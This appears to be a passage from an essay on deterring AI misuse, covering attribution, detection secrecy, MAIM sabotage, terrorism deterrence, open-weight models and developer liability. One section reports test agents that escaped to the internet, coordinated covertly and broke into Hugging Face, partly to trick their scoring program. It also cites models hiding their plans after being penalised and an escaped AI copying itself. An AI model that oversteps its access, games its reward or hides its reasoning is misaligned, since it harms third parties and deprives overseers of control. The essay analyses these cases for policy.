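Ambiguous evidence is equally likely with or without an attack, so retaliating on it deters nobody. An attack makes strong evidence about 33 percentage points more likely. Without commitment, strong evidence leads to retaliation half the time, so attacking raises the attacker's risk of retaliation by about 17 points. This is less than the 25 points needed to deter even an attack with the smaller gain, so the attacker takes every opportunity. Committing to retaliate 75% of the time after strong evidence raises the added risk to 25 points, which is just enough to deter the smaller-gain attack.

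Attacks fall by half. (The paper gives the new attack probability as 1/4, which is right if it includes the times when no opportunity to attack arises.) Because attacks are rarer, ambiguous evidence is now a false alarm three times out of four instead of half the time, so the defender stops acting on it. With the payoffs the paper uses, the defender's average loss falls from about 0.43 to 0.26.

A developer could announce that it will always report a verified customer to the police for serious, confirmed harm, and that a single classifier flag will never lead to more than a review. The second promise weakens deterrence only slightly and reassures innocent users. Baliga and colleagues suggest that governments commit themselves through declarations, treaties and standing military orders. The United States has already let the head of its Cyber Command make many decisions about retaliation with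 little consultation. Such delegation makes hesitation less likely, which is a disadvantage when the evidence is poor, unless the orders also specify when commanders should hold back.

Baliga and colleagues also criticise Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who used it, and relying on it becomes more dangerous as deterrence improves, because false alarms then make up a larger share of apparent attacks.

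### How much to reveal about detection

A developer has to convince misusers that it catches people, without helping them avoid detection. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the developer punishes everyone it detects, and there are 1,000 potential misusers whose gains from misuse are spread evenly between zero and the full loss from punishment. If they all believe they face a 10% chance of punishment, that belief deters a tenth of them.

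| What the developer reveals | Chance misusers expect | Actual chance | Go ahead | Caught | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 40% | 900 | 360 | 540 |
| Its overall success rate | 40% | 40% | 600 | 240 | 360 |
| Its methods | 20% | 20% | 800 | 160 | 640 |

Publishing the success rate gives the best result. Publishing the methods halves the chance of detection but still leads to less misuse than silence, because under silence misusers expect only a 10% chance of detection. But 640 misusers escape detection when the methods are published, compared with 540 under silence. Silence might be better if catching people prevents a lot of further harm, for example by exposing a network of accounts.

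The second row assumes that misusers believe the developer's claim of a 40% success rate, but they have reason to doubt it, because a developer with poor detection would also want to make that claim. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies a related game, in which a defender sends signals about its ability to retaliate and attributes attacks imperfectly. In some equilibria, noisy signals deter the attacker and benefit the defender, but in another the defender benefits by luring the attacker into attacking more.

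Their signals concern retaliation, and revealing them does not teach the attacker to avoid detection, so the result covers only half of the developer's dilemma. It still suggests that imprecise signals can be useful, which is encouraging for a developer that wants to keep its methods secret. Luring attackers is harder to justify. The British police could welcome visitors to their fake booters because those sites did no damage, but a developer that encouraged real misuse in order to punish it would be risking other people's safety.

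A developer can make its threat believable by publishing the results of its detection work while keeping its methods secret. Arrests and convictions are more convincing than a claimed success rate, because a developer that caught nobody could not produce them. An outside auditor could also test the detection system in private and publish only the proportion of test cases the system caught. This would give misusers a reason to believe the figure, although the system might catch a smaller proportion of real misuse.

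### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) borrow from nuclear strategy most directly. They describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid to dominate the world through AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They worry that if only one state had *superintelligence*, or AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, it might develop weapons that overcame every rival's nuclear forces, or might lose control of the AI.

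The threat escalates in steps. States spy on each other's AI projects, and if one looks dangerous, they begin with covert sabotage. If that is not enough, they move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes the energy supply among the possible targets. A state that expects all this should hesitate to start such a project.

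To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that states discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They add that states should not protect their projects so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible. This last proposal resembles the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

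For a threat of retaliation to be believable, states have to be able to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are poor indicators, because a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its rivals. Progress may also be too fast to follow or spread over too many laboratories, and spying could raise tensions, particularly if it also involves theft. Missing a breakthrough could be disastrous for a state, but it could also start a needless conflict by mistaking a national cloud service for a superintelligence project.

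Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would improve visibility through inspections and other forms of verification. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, argues that this is circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need the inspections to know when sabotage is justified. Espionage could give them that information instead if it worked well enough, which Arnold doubts.

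Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear threshold for a response. Hendrycks and colleagues' main candidate for such a threshold in AI is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. MIRI objects that companies will approach this point gradually, without any single step that obviously justifies an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages are arguably visible already, because AI engineering relies so much on coding agents.

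Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with vague lines, citing the American power grid as an example, and that rivals can clarify those lines through continuing talks. The lack of an attack on the grid is weak evidence, though, because potential attackers may have had other reasons to leave it alone. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, whereas MIRI notes that others expect it to happen too fast for anyone to respond.

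The threat of sabotage may not be enough to deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses about as much by giving up its project to avoid sabotage as by continuing and being sabotaged. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 5, and sabotage has a 90% chance of stopping it. Going ahead is still worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, so sabotage alone would deter the state only if it succeeded more than 95% of the time. At 90%, rivals would also have to impose a penalty of at least about 5.6 whenever the sabotage succeeds.

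MIRI doubts that sabotage could come close to such a success rate. Developers can restart from an earlier copy of a model, and even the Stuxnet worm probably damaged only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. In two tabletop exercises MIRI mentions, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both carried on more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a delay useful in itself. They add that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions to everyone else.

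The further penalty would probably mean attacking something other than the AI project, which brings war closer. Protecting AI projects from sabotage has a similar effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack in a crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that states would attack threatening projects anyway, so agreed steps are safer than improvised ones. That is a reasonable case for talks and inspections but a less convincing one for threats, particularly if Rendall and colleagues are right that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence.

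Other proposals rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand hostile uses of advanced AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

MAIM differs from punishing misuse because the saboteur acts on what a project might produce, without waiting for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The prospect of losing the project deters whether or not the victim can tell who sabotaged it. A prosecutor has to wait for an offence and then prove who committed it. Waiting lets some harm happen, but it largely avoids the dispute over thresholds, since a court trying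 a fraudster does not have to predict what an unfinished AI system will be able to do.

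## Misusers and models that punishment does not reach

Waiting for an offence before responding makes sense only if someone can still punish the offender and the harm done in the meantime is bearable. Some kinds of misuse fail one or both of these conditions.

### Attackers who expect to die

If an attacker expects to die, L, the loss from punishment, is close to zero, even if the defender detects the misuse, identifies the attacker and is ready to respond. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge killed herself, so no court could try her. Better attribution can even raise G, the gain from the attack, because an attacker who wants attention for a cause or a grievance gains when investigators publish their name.

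The closest research is on terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government said in its security strategy that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists. In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) list three reasons sceptics gave: terrorists seemed irrational, they were willing to die, and they had no known location where a state could retaliate. Trager and Zagorcheva think the sceptics paid too much attention to the suicide bomber just before the attack. Whatever is true of individuals, terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose methods that serve them, and some cooperate with groups whose beliefs they oppose.

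A large attack also needs leaders, financiers and people to arrange supplies, and many of them do not plan to die. A financier can lose money, liberty and social standing, so L is large for him or her. After a major attack, governments can focus their investigators on tracing the money, and a record of doing so may deter other financiers.

Threatening to punish helpers deters less if the group can easily replace them, which Trager and Zagorcheva say is often the case. AI may weaken this threat further. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the US Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that AI reduces the talent, materials and time needed to create serious threats. If a model supplies knowledge that an attacker would otherwise have to get from a specialist, the police have one fewer accomplice to deter.

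Plots are also easier to deter early, when success is uncertain. In Trager and Zagorcheva's account, a plotter gives up if the expected penalty exceeds the value of a successful attack multiplied by its chance of success. Suppose a plotter values success at 100. On the final day, when the attack has a 90% chance of success, the expected penalty must exceed 90 to deter the plotter. At the outset, when the chance is perhaps 10%, it only has to exceed 10. Planning for the September 2001 attacks began as early as 1996, so for years a smaller threat might have been enough.

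Early preparations are often the hardest to detect, but a plotter who consults a hosted model leaves a record of them. The developer may therefore see part of a plot that the police would miss. Punishment still fails to deter someone who puts an enormous value on success. If the plotter values success at 10,000, even a 10% chance of it is worth 1,000.

### Threatening the cause

Some people who would give their lives for a cause are unwilling to endanger the cause itself. Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, an armed group in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its political goals, and could withdraw these concessions if the group cooperated with al-Qaida. Trager and Zagorcheva think this pressure might even get the group to provide intelligence on people linked to al-Qaida.

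They also cite a 1996 agreement in which Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, promised not to attack targets inside Israel, while Israel and its Lebanese allies promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally limited the conflict. War broke out a few months after their article appeared, so the agreement held for about ten years at most.

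This approach requires an organisation with aims that a government can partly grant. A government has nothing to offer a lone attacker who only wants to kill as many people as possible. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that no threat will deter highly motivated terrorists whose preferences are exactly opposed to the state's, although they think few groups fit this description. They warn that such a group may pause its attacks to prepare a larger strike, and that this "temporary deterrence" can make a government complacent.

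Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, accepts that a government could in theory deter some members and supporters of terrorist groups. But Fisher argues that the United States could do so only with threats that violate its own values, such as overthrowing governments, retaliating with nuclear weapons or killing terrorists' relatives. Terrorists know that the United States is reluctant to carry out such threats, so the threats are not credible. The United States would also struggle to assure groups like al-Qaida that it will spare them if they refrain from attacking, because they know that it wants to eradicate them.

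Fisher's objection is more convincing for governments that might supply weapons than for individual helpers, because a court can imprison a financier and a government can freeze the financier's assets without doing anything so extreme. *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024), a review of two decades of research, lists a 2023 study by Wolfowicz and colleagues. According to its title, that study found that more arrests and convictions deter terrorism but longer sentences do not. If this is right, terrorists respond to punishment more like ordinary criminals than the image of the fearless fanatic suggests.

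For AI misuse, the research supports targeting the people who supply an attacker with money, stolen accounts or tools. It gives little hope of deterring an attacker who works alone, has no political aims and expects to die.

### Offenders whom nobody will arrest

Other misusers have plenty to lose but live where no police force will arrest them, so r, the chance that punishment follows, is close to zero. Politics can also prevent punishment after an arrest. The authorities caught the hijackers of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in 1985, but Italy released the leader of the group responsible. Trager and Zagorcheva explain that the American government was unwilling to damage diplomatic relations to get Italy to act differently. They argue that a government should consider the effect on future offenders when it decides whether to accept such damage. Deterring several later attacks might justify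 a quarrel with an ally even if punishing one person does not.

A government can also threaten whoever shelters the offender. Sin calls this indirect deterrence and gives the example of the United States warning Iran that it will hold Iran accountable if Hezbollah attacks American interests. The threat depends on Iran having enough influence over Hezbollah to prevent the attack, and on Hezbollah needing Iranian support.

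Trager and Zagorcheva expect a powerful state to respond more forcefully to larger attacks. A sponsor may therefore feel safe supporting small attacks but not very large ones. By the same reasoning, a government might tolerate a gang that uses AI to defraud foreigners but stop it from seeking a biological weapon. Indirect deterrence would then do little about the most common misuse, though it could help with the most dangerous.

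Even a determined government can't pursue every group at once, so two groups that attack together may each expect it to have too few investigators and soldiers to retaliate effectively against both. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest threatening to concentrate on whichever group proves more dangerous, which gives each a reason to be a little less violent than the other. Unlike the fixed focus on Russia and China that Baliga and colleagues criticise, this approach can make any group the main target.

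### Harm that punishment cannot repair

Deterrence can work on almost everyone and still be inadequate if a single failure would be catastrophic. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if they did not fear punishment, and the threat deters 99% of them. If all 1,000 are fraudsters who would each take $20,000, the ten who go ahead cost their victims $200,000 instead of $20 million. Banks can refund some victims, and courts can order the fraudsters to repay what they took.

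If the ten are trying to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. The table shows what happens at other levels of deterrence. (All the numbers are invented, and the attackers' chances are independent of each other.)

| Share deterred | People who go ahead | Total fraud losses | Chance of at least one mass-casualty attack |
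|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | $20 million | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 100 | $2 million | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 10 | $200,000 | 65% |
| 99.9% | 1 | $20,000 | 10% |

Deterring 90% of offenders prevents 90% of the losses when they are fraudsters, but hardly changes the chance of a catastrophe when they are would-be mass killers. Reducing that chance to about 1% by deterrence alone would require deterring 99.99% of the would-be killers.

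The defender could get the same result by deterring 99% of the 1,000 attackers and using safeguards to cut each remaining attacker's chance of success from 10% to 0.1%. The ten who remain are likely to be unusually determined, so their chance of success may be higher than the original group's average.

Penalties also have a limit. A court can imprison someone for life for killing ten people, but it cannot do much more to someone who kills ten thousand, so L stays about the same even when the harm is a thousand times greater.

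Attribution may fail too. Generous and colleagues point out that deterrence requires an aggressor to expect some chance of getting caught, and that AI could lead to weapons whose origins are very hard to trace, such as biological weapons that take a long time to produce visible effects. If the first symptoms appeared months after the attacker had used a hosted model, the developer might already have deleted the ordinary conversation logs.

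Threats of punishment can still help if they apply before the attack. According to Sin, a government can try to deter a group from acquiring chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons while continuing to fight the group by other means. Similarly, the police can arrest someone for trying to obtain a biological weapon while there is still time to prevent its use. But the defender has to detect the preparations, and cannot accept missing even a few cases.

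### Open-weight models and displacement

Deterrence fails at the detection step for open-weight models, because the developer has no usage records to search. According to Tech Policy Press (2024), an online technology policy publication, a developer's means of responding to incidents, such as bans and usage limits, are also "minimal or non-existent" for these models.

A misuser who switches from a hosted model to an open-weight one avoids any risk of being caught through the developer's monitoring, but police can still trace them by starting from the victims.

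In another invented example, a fraudster can earn $20,000 with a monitored model, at an expected penalty of $12,000, or $15,000 with an unmonitored one at no risk. The monitored model is worth only $8,000 after the expected penalty, so the fraudster uses the unmonitored one and the fraud still takes place. The next table shows how the choice changes with the penalty.

| Case | Monitored model | Unmonitored model | Fraudster's choice |
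|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $20,000 | $15,000 | Monitored |
| $12,000 expected penalty on the monitored model | $8,000 | $15,000 | Unmonitored |
| The same penalty doubled | −$4,000 | $15,000 | Unmonitored |
| $12,000 on the monitored model, plus $16,000 for the fraud whichever model is used | −$8,000 | −$1,000 | Neither |

If the monitored model were the only one, the $12,000 penalty would not make the fraudster give up, because the fraud would still be worth $8,000. But any penalty above $5,000, the difference between the two models, makes the fraudster switch, so doubling the penalty achieves nothing further. To stop the fraud, the defender needs a threat that applies whichever model the fraudster uses, for example from police who investigate the victims' complaints.

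Displacement can still reduce the harm. If the victims lose as much as the fraudster earns, their losses fall by a quarter, from $20,000 to $15,000. If the unmonitored model cannot do the task, misuse cannot move to it, but the expected penalty would still have to exceed $20,000 to deter misuse of the monitored model.

### How long the advantage lasts

The protection offered by the threat of punishment depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues judged that open models were "not far behind" industry's, but did not give the gap in months.

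Suppose, for illustration, that a hosted model gains a dangerous capability in January and an open-weight model matches it six months later. Until July, anyone who uses the capability risks detection by the hosted model's developer. After that, they can use the open-weight model instead, and its developer cannot recall the copies. A twelve-month lag would double this period of protection, but the protection would still end.

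Six months is short compared with many criminal investigations. In South Korea, the ringleader was arrested 13 months after the first attacks. If an investigation into misuse of the new capability took that long, an open-weight model would have offered the same capability for seven months before the arrest. Publicity from the arrest could still deter misuse of later hosted models, but it would come too late to protect this capability. Expecting an eventual arrest may deter misusers from the start, but the developer then has to convince them before it has any cases to show.

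As long as hosted models stay ahead of models that anyone can run, monitoring continues to protect against misuse of their newest capabilities. It offers much less protection against misuse for which older models are already good enough. This probably includes writing scam messages, since small models that anyone can run already write political propaganda.

A single figure for the lag can also be misleading, because an open-weight model may catch up quickly on one harmful task and slowly on another. A very large model may also need expensive hardware, which makes it less valuable to a fraudster even if its answers are just as good.

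The time before a capability spreads can be used for preparation as well as punishment. Generous and colleagues regard it as a critical window for warning governments about new threats. Among other responses, they discuss a distributed system of rapid countermeasures against chemical and biological weapons. Such preparations would help against an attacker using any model, but governments have been reluctant to spend money on threats that may never materialise. Generous and colleagues say they have not found a satisfactory answer to dangerous capabilities becoming widely available.

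### Harm that no person ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes the attack, drawing on the published investigations. Agents had turned a software repository inside OpenAI into a message board and found a way onto the internet. Those involved in the attack were working on a test of hacking skills with 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved.

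About 1,200 agents used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's staff had built the environment, granted the access and set the tasks, but no human directed the attack, so it does not count as misuse.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. The difficulty was in the response rather than in detection or attribution, because there was no human attacker whom the threat of punishment could have deterred.

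Legal scholars Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor argued in 2024 for using deterrence-style measures against harm by autonomous AI. The idea is plausible partly because developers train models with rewards and penalties, so a penalty can make an action less likely. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents most often joined because they were curious about the program that scored their work and wanted to trick it. Systems that respond so strongly to a score might also respond to a penalty for breaking into other companies' computers. There is also evidence that models can behave differently when they infer that they are being tested, so the prospect of detection may affect their behavior.

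Lemieux and Abouzeid find nothing in the incidents they studied that corresponds to classical deterrence, in which an offender holds back because they expect to be punished. Some agents refused to join the attack, but one explained that the activity was "clearly unethical", which is not evidence that it feared punishment. The agents also bore none of the attack's consequences, which fell on OpenAI and Hugging Face.

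A penalty during training can change a model even if the model never anticipates punishment. Such a penalty is closer to repairing a safeguard than to deterring an offender. The repair can also go wrong. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised models for writing down plans to misbehave. The models learned to hide their intentions and kept misbehaving.

Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this to restrictive deterrence, in which human offenders change how they offend but do not stop, although they do not claim that the cause is the same. They worry that a developer could destroy the evidence it needs for detection, so they recommend keeping what it penalises separate from what it monitors. Penalising a harmful action may be useful, but penalising the written reasoning that reveals it could make the next incident harder to find.

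Generous and colleagues consider a more extreme case, a powerful AI outside human control. They doubt that it would weigh consequences as deterrence requires. A system that tries to preserve itself might respond to a threat of being shut down, but they argue that even force might have little effect if it could copy itself and secure its own computing power. They recommend studying such systems on isolated machines and preparing teams to respond if one escapes.

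The agents in the Hugging Face attack were still running on systems that OpenAI could monitor and restrict. The company had tested them without its usual product safeguards and without a monitor reading their reasoning. OpenAI's own assessment, made in hindsight, is that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This suggests that better containment could have stopped the attack without the need to deter the agents.

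Lemieux and Abouzeid place the duty to prevent such harm entirely on the people and organisations that control the agents and their surroundings, not on the AI system. In the Hugging Face case, they hold the developer mainly responsible. Unlike the agents, a developer has money and a reputation to lose, and can anticipate a penalty when it decides how carefully to run a test.

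## Making developers answer for misuse of their models

A developer is easier to threaten than many of the people who misuse its models, because it has a known address and assets that a court can seize. A government that cannot deter a suicidal attacker or arrest a foreign hacker may still be able to make the developer more careful. Nuclear strategists have debated a similar idea for about twenty years, in which the threat is aimed at a state that supplies a terrorist group.

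### Holding states responsible for terrorists' bombs

Terrorists need highly enriched uranium or plutonium to build a nuclear bomb, and both are scarce. According to the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, every route to a bomb depends on something a state does or neglects to do. It counts nine states with nuclear weapons and 26 with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks.

Gallucci (2006), in *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe*, argued that traditional deterrence does not work on groups bent on a nuclear attack, and that eliminating them before they attack is risky and often difficult. He proposed *expanded deterrence*, in which the United States would threaten to retaliate against states that gave terrorists nuclear material or let it leak to them. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) recommends a similar "negligence doctrine" and compares it to *negligent entrustment* in American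 law, under which someone who hands a gun to a person they have reason to think dangerous can be liable for the resulting harm.

American policy moved in this direction. In October 2006, President George W. Bush said the United States would hold North Korea accountable if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to terrorists. In February 2008, his national security adviser extended the warning to any state that supported or enabled terrorists' efforts to get such weapons. In *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, Levi (2008) wrote that this wording seemed to allow retaliation even for an accidental loss.

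The United States could carry out such a threat only if it knew where the material came from. In *nuclear forensics*, investigators extract identifying information from nuclear material and compare it with records of known stocks, called signatures. Levi considered American abilities substantial but limited by an incomplete database of signatures, which other states would have to help fill. Even perfect tracing would be very unlikely to show whether a state's leaders had authorised the transfer. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) also described the prospects for deterrence as uncertain, but called for the best possible tracing to help the United States respond after an attack.

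Lieber and Press (2013) were more optimistic in *The Sham of All Fears*. Nobody has data on nuclear terrorism, so they examined how often investigators identify the group behind an ordinary terrorist attack. Their database covered more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?* The table adds two lower rates, one from Leah's (2013) review of their work in *Article Review 25* and one from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

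| Attacks | Share traced to a perpetrator |
|---|---|
| All attacks | 40–45%, depending on how researchers code the cases |
| Up to 4 deaths | 40% |
| 100 or more deaths | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, on the territory of the US or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

Lieber and Press explain the pattern by arguing that governments search harder for the culprits when an attack is worse. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, credits phone intercepts, informants, routine police work and tips from allies with identifying culprits, and says that attribution does not depend on nuclear forensics. They expect that once the group is known, its sponsor will be simple to identify, because a state would entrust a bomb only to a group it had worked with for years, and most groups have only one or two state sponsors. In 2013, Pakistan was the only sponsor of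 terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

The 97% figure rests on only 37 attacks, so one more unsolved case would have lowered it to 95%. It also measures how often investigators identified the group that attacked, not whoever supplied its weapons. A reader of their post asked how many attributions relied on the group's own admission, which matters because a secret sponsor would not admit its role. Leah adds that the material could come from an individual, such as the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, rather than a government. Lieber and Press studied deliberate transfers, so their argument gives less support for threatening states that are merely careless.

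### Levi's case against punishing carelessness

Levi supported threatening North Korea, whose leaders might sell nuclear material on purpose, but thought the same threat against Russia or Pakistan would make nuclear terrorism more likely. Both countries already had a strong reason to guard their stocks, because terrorists might use a stolen bomb on Moscow or Islamabad. An American military attack on Russia was implausible, and economic penalties would be much weaker.

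The threat would also discourage these states from cooperating. If Russia let American experts into its facilities to improve security, it would give them information they could later use to trace material to Russia. If a bomb went missing, telling Washington would be the best way to recover it, but would also remove any chance of avoiding blame. After one explosion, the United States would need the supplier's help to prevent a second.

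Levi therefore recommended that the United States promise not to punish any state that reported a theft. He wanted American allies to make the same promise, since Russia, for example, might still keep quiet if France reserved the right to punish it. The United States could still press states to improve their security in other ways, such as by making sales of sensitive technology conditional on high standards.

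He considered a narrower threat, to punish only states that knew of a theft and concealed it. He rejected this because investigators would find it extremely hard to establish what officials knew, and because any threat would still discourage Pakistan from opening its facilities.

### Comparing developers with nuclear states

The developer of a hosted model may be able to tell whether its model was used in an attack more reliably than a laboratory could identify the source of a bomb, because its logs can show what the attacker asked and when. But outsiders may struggle to tell which model an attacker used, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. The company that would have to pay often holds the best evidence. Washington could not force Moscow to hand over its records, but a court can order a company to produce its own, provided it has kept them.

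Models are also much easier to replace than plutonium. An attacker can divide the work between several hosted models or use an open-weight one, and it may be unclear how much each model contributed. If Lieber and Press's finding carries over, investigators will work much harder to determine this after the most destructive attacks than after a $20,000 fraud.

Carelessness is harder to identify in a developer than in a state that loses a bomb. The state has almost certainly failed to guard the bomb properly, and international guidelines describe how it should have done so. A developer gives millions of people access to its model on purpose, and no known safeguard stops every misuser, so misuse alone does not show that the developer was negligent. A court also has to ask what the developer knew about the risk and what precautions it could reasonably have taken.

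Some of Levi's objections are weaker when applied to developers. Misuse mostly harms people other than the developer, so the developer has less reason of its own to prevent it than Russia has to guard its bombs. A threat of damages is also believable, because courts regularly order companies to pay them. But his warning about disclosure applies almost unchanged. A developer that discovers that its model contributed to a crime can help the police and warn other developers, but doing so may give victims evidence for a lawsuit.

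### Weil's proposal for near misses

A *tort* is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that tort law should be the main way of controlling the risks of frontier AI. He was responding to three scholars who wanted tort law to fill gaps until regulation arrived.

In the United States, the clearest ground for victims to sue an AI developer is *negligence*, which requires them to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts interpret reasonable care narrowly. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would be unlikely to have to pay damages if someone got past its safeguards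 and used its model for a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.

Weil would replace this with *strict liability*, which American law already applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. The company would pay for foreseeable harm however careful it had been. It would then have a reason to delay releasing a model if the best available safeguards were not good enough.

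But even strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. As an invented example, suppose a developer and its insurers could pay at most $100 billion, and its model has a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. The average harm is $10 billion a year, but the average cost to the developer is only $100 million, because it goes bankrupt after paying the first 1% of the damage. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would prevent $5 billion of harm a year on average, but it would save the developer only $50 million, so the developer has no financial reason to adopt it. The developer also has no financial reason to worry more about a $20 trillion catastrophe than a $10 trillion one.

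Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would award *punitive damages*, which are added to the victim's compensation, for near misses, in which a model does limited harm in a way that could easily have been disastrous. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon that injured three people but could have killed a million, the developer would compensate the three and also pay for the risk to everyone else.

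To cover the whole risk in the example, punitive damages for each near miss would have to equal $10 trillion divided by the expected number of near misses per catastrophe.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Damages needed for each | Most the developer can pay | Share of the risk covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $100 billion | 100% |
| 100 | $100 billion | $100 billion | 100% |
| 10 | $1 trillion | $100 billion | 10% |

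If near misses are rare, the developer again runs out of money before it has paid for the risk. Weil acknowledges this limit and says governments might then have to approve models before release, as they do with medicines.

Developers could also respond by preventing near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. In the discussion of his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger. He would make punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the risk of the smaller harm is linked to the risk of catastrophe, so a developer would pay most when precautions against the first would also have reduced the second. Courts would have to estimate both that link and the size of a disaster that never happened.

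Levi's worry about disclosure also applies here. The three victims of the biological attack can sue without the developer's help if they know that the attacker used its model. If only the developer knows, reporting the near miss could cost it billions of dollars. Without some reward for disclosure, the proposal could lead developers to hide the warnings it relies on.

In his summary, Weil acknowledges that existing law is a poor fit, because American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour and have no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. It could also require developers to buy liability insurance in proportion to a model's dangerous capabilities, so they would have to convince an insurer before releasing it. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February 2026 talk where he was to present the same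 three measures.

### Ball's case against liability

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that a developer should pay if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people, but he objects to making it pay for what customers do. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody sues the electricity company over a criminal's use of electricity. Ball expects AI to become just as fundamental to the economy. He also thinks courts would find it hard to say which misuses a developer could not have foreseen, since people could use human-level intelligence for almost anything.

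He also doubts that courts would put the blame in the right place. Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up and built partly on Anthropic's model. If a business used Manus and harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, regardless of its share of the blame. Few tort cases reach trial, and juries can award very different sums for similar injuries. Only about half of the money goes to victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the American government's compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

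The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a model may write the fraudster's words, which a phone company only carries, and the model's developer can train it to refuse. Ball himself says that if criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds a day, it would be unjust to leave the whole burden to the police and taxpayers.

He proposes that a developer that opts in and passes a yearly audit get a *safe harbour*, or legal protection, from tort claims over users' misuse. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. A government commission would license several private regulators, which would set safety standards and compete for developers. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient regulator, the commission could withdraw a negligent regulator's license, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection.

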